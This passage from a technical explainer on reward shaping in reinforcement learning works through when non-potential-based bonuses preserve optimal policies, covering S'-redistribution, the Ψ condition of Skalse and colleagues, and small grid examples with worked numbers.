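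The test relies on the agent being able to step back. In the 2 × 2 grid with its one-way move, no two different two-step routes have the same start and end, so the test has no routes to compare, and even the unsafe bonus for stepping down would pass.

### A move that the agent cannot influence

When the agent has no choice of action in a state, a bonus can be harmless even though no potential produces it. Suppose the agent has only one action in start, and that action leads to middle or end with unknown probabilities. In middle, the agent can move to end or wait. It can never return to start.

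| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| start | the only move | middle, end |
| middle | finish | end |
| middle | wait | middle |
| end | the only move | end |

No potential function produces a bonus of 3 for the step from start to middle, for the same reason as in the necessity proof. But the agent has either received the bonus or missed it before it makes its first choice, so the bonus cannot change whether finishing or waiting is better, whatever the probabilities and the task reward.

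Such a bonus can be unsafe in some graphs even without distinguishing actions. Replace waiting with an action that leads from middle back to start. Start still has a single action, so its two next states still lack distinguishing actions. Suppose start's action always leads to middle, and the task reward is −1 for going back and 0 for everything else. Without the bonus, the agent should finish, because each trip back has a reward of −1. With the bonus, each round trip from middle gains −1 + 0.9 · 3 = 1.7, so the agent should never finish.

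In this second graph, a safe term has to be potential-based. Under F alone, going back to start must be worth the same as finishing, whatever the unknown probabilities are. The value of finishing does not depend on them, so the value of start cannot either. This requires landing in middle and landing in end to give the same shaped total. Distinguishing actions are therefore sufficient for the theorem but not necessary. Jenner and colleagues leave open how far one can weaken their assumption.

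A transition graph also cannot record that a move is unreliable, only that a transition is impossible. If the designer knows that every move in a grid succeeds with probability 0.8, as in the 1999 experiments, that knowledge rules out the dynamics used in the proof, because they make some moves certain.

### Known dynamics and an unknown task

Suppose the designer knows all the transition probabilities but still wants a shaping term that works for every task reward. The argument from a zero task reward still applies, so every policy must be optimal under F alone. But the designer now has to balance the shaping rewards only on average over the next states:

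Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [F(s, a, s′) + γW(s′)] = W(s)

The equation must hold for every action in every state the agent can reach. A term can satisfy it by being potential-based, with or without an extra term that averages to zero for each action. Adding the extra term is an instance of what *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* calls S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward.

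The extra freedom depends on the exact probabilities. Suppose an action leads to middle or to end with probability 0.5 each, and the shaping term adds 50 for middle and subtracts 50 for end. The average is 0. If the true probability of reaching middle is 0.51, the average is 0.51 · 50 − 0.49 · 50 = 1, which can easily change the best action.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Given two sets of dynamics and any target value for each action in each state, there is a redistribution that changes nothing under the first dynamics and, wherever the two dynamics differ, makes each action's expected reward under the second equal to its target. They have in mind a reward function learned in a simulator and then used in the real world, where the dynamics are slightly different.

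The theorem does not limit the size of the rewards, and the rewards it needs grow as the two dynamics become more alike. To produce an average of L after a change in probability from p to q, the shaping term must add L(1 − p)/(q − p) in one case and subtract Lp/(q − p) in the other. A term that adds and subtracts only 1 would produce an average of 0.02 in the example. Unlike large redistributions, small ones are therefore fairly robust to small errors in the model, and a potential-based term needs no model.

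### Known dynamics and a known task

If the task reward is also fixed, many more shaping terms become harmless. Take the three-state environment with the task rewards from the Bellman proof, where the direct route is worth 5 and the detour 5.4. A bonus of 0.3 for the direct step raises the direct route to 5.3, so the detour remains the best choice. A bonus of 0.5 raises the direct route to 5.5 and makes it the best choice. Neither bonus is potential-based, since their route discrepancies, −0.3 and −0.5, are nonzero.

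Shaping changes the detour's lead over the direct route from 0.4 to 0.4 + Δ, so it preserves the optimal policy for this task whenever Δ is greater than −0.4. Only shaping terms with Δ = 0 preserve the optimal policy for every task.

The bonus of 0.3 reduces the lead from 0.4 to 0.1, so a mistake looks only a quarter as serious in the shaped environment as it is in the original one. If training ends with a policy that takes the direct route half the time, that policy is only 0.05 below the optimum in the shaped environment but 0.2 below it in the original. With a potential-based term, the two losses would be equal.

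Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition for any environment with known dynamics. The original and the shaped environment have the same optimal policies if and only if there is a function Ψ that gives each state a number such that

Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R.

Every state has at least one action that is optimal in the original environment, so at least one action attains equality. Ψ(s) is therefore the maximum of the left-hand side over all actions. This is the Bellman optimality equation for the state values of the shaped environment, and its only solution is V*shaped, so the actions that attain equality are the optimal actions in the shaped environment. By the condition, they are also the optimal actions in the original one. Conversely, if the two environments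 have the same optimal actions, Ψ = V*shaped satisfies the condition.

In the example, the equalities fix Ψ completely. The repeated move in end gives Ψ(end) = 0, the move out of middle gives Ψ(middle) = 6, and the detour gives Ψ(start) = 0.9 · 6 = 5.4. The direct step must then stay below 5.4. A bonus of 0.3 brings it to 5.3, which is within the bound, but a bonus of 0.5 brings it to 5.5, which is too high.

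*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper about inferring rewards from behaviour, uses the same class of changes alongside several narrower ones. For γ below 1, each narrower change corresponds to a simple choice of Ψ.

| Change to the task reward | Ψ(s) |
|---|---|
| potential-based shaping | V*(s) − Φ(s) |
| S′-redistribution | V*(s) |
| multiplication by a positive number c | cV*(s) |
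| adding a constant k to every reward | V*(s) + k/(1 − γ) |

The full class is much larger than these four. We can choose any Ψ, give the optimal actions the expected reward that makes the two sides equal, and give every other action less. For example, with Ψ = 0, a reward of −1,000 for the direct step and 0 for everything else gives the same optimal policy as the original task. But this requires knowing which actions are optimal, and a designer who already knows that has little need for shaping.

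The condition is slightly too strict for a designer who only wants the agent to do well, because it also fails when shaping only breaks a tie between two optimal actions. Shaping does no harm if at least one action attains equality in each state and every such action is optimal under R. Forbes and colleagues, whose condition also preserves ties, point out that two policies equally good for the task can collect different bonuses, so a designer who wants to keep both has to make their total bonuses equal.

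### Comparing a bonus with the gap between actions

With Ψ = V*, the condition holds, and the optimal policies stay the same, if the best actions receive no bonus and every other action receives a bonus that is, on average, smaller than its gap, V*(s) − Q*(s, a). The left-hand side of the condition is then V*(s) for a best action and less for any other action.

The rule applies even if the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly. Suppose the agent can also wait in start for a task reward of 0. Waiting once and then taking the detour is worth 0.9 · 5.4 = 4.86, so the gap is 0.54. With a bonus of 0.5 for each wait, waiting forever is worth 5, which is less than 5.4. With a bonus of 0.6, waiting forever is worth 6, so the agent never leaves.

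A bonus for a correct action can do more damage than a bonus for a wrong one. Suppose the direct step has a task reward of 5.9, which makes the direct route better than the detour by 0.5. Now add a bonus of 1 for the move out of middle, which is the best action there because it is the only one. The bonus raises the value of the detour to 0.9 · (6 + 1) = 6.3, so the agent wrongly takes the detour from start. This happens because the bonus raises the value of middle, and therefore of every action that leads there.

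A cruder bound applies even if bonuses can fall on any action. When no shaping reward exceeds b in size, no Q-value changes by more than b/(1 − γ). A state's single best action therefore stays the best if its lead over the next one is greater than 2b/(1 − γ). For a lead of 0.4 and γ = 0.9, this guarantees that the best action doesn't change only for b below 0.02. The bound is far stricter than the example requires, because it allows for bonuses that accumulate over an endless trajectory.

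These comparisons use Q-values, which the designer usually doesn't know before training. The test for a potential uses only the table of shaping rewards, so it can't account for the size of the gaps. For the bonus of 0.3 on the direct step, the necessity proof constructs an environment where the task reward is −0.15 for the direct step and 0 for everything else. There the bonus changes the best action from the detour to the direct route. In the designer's own environment, the detour is better by 0.4, so it remains the best action after the same bonus is added.

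When a shaping term fails the test, the designer learns that it misleads the agent in some environment, but not whether it does so in the current one. A later change to the task can also make a harmless term misleading. If the reward at the end of the detour falls from 6 to 5.8, the detour is worth 5.22, which is still more than the direct route's 5. But the lead of 0.22 is now smaller than the bonus of 0.3, so the agent switches to the direct route. A potential-based term would not need to be checked again after such a change.
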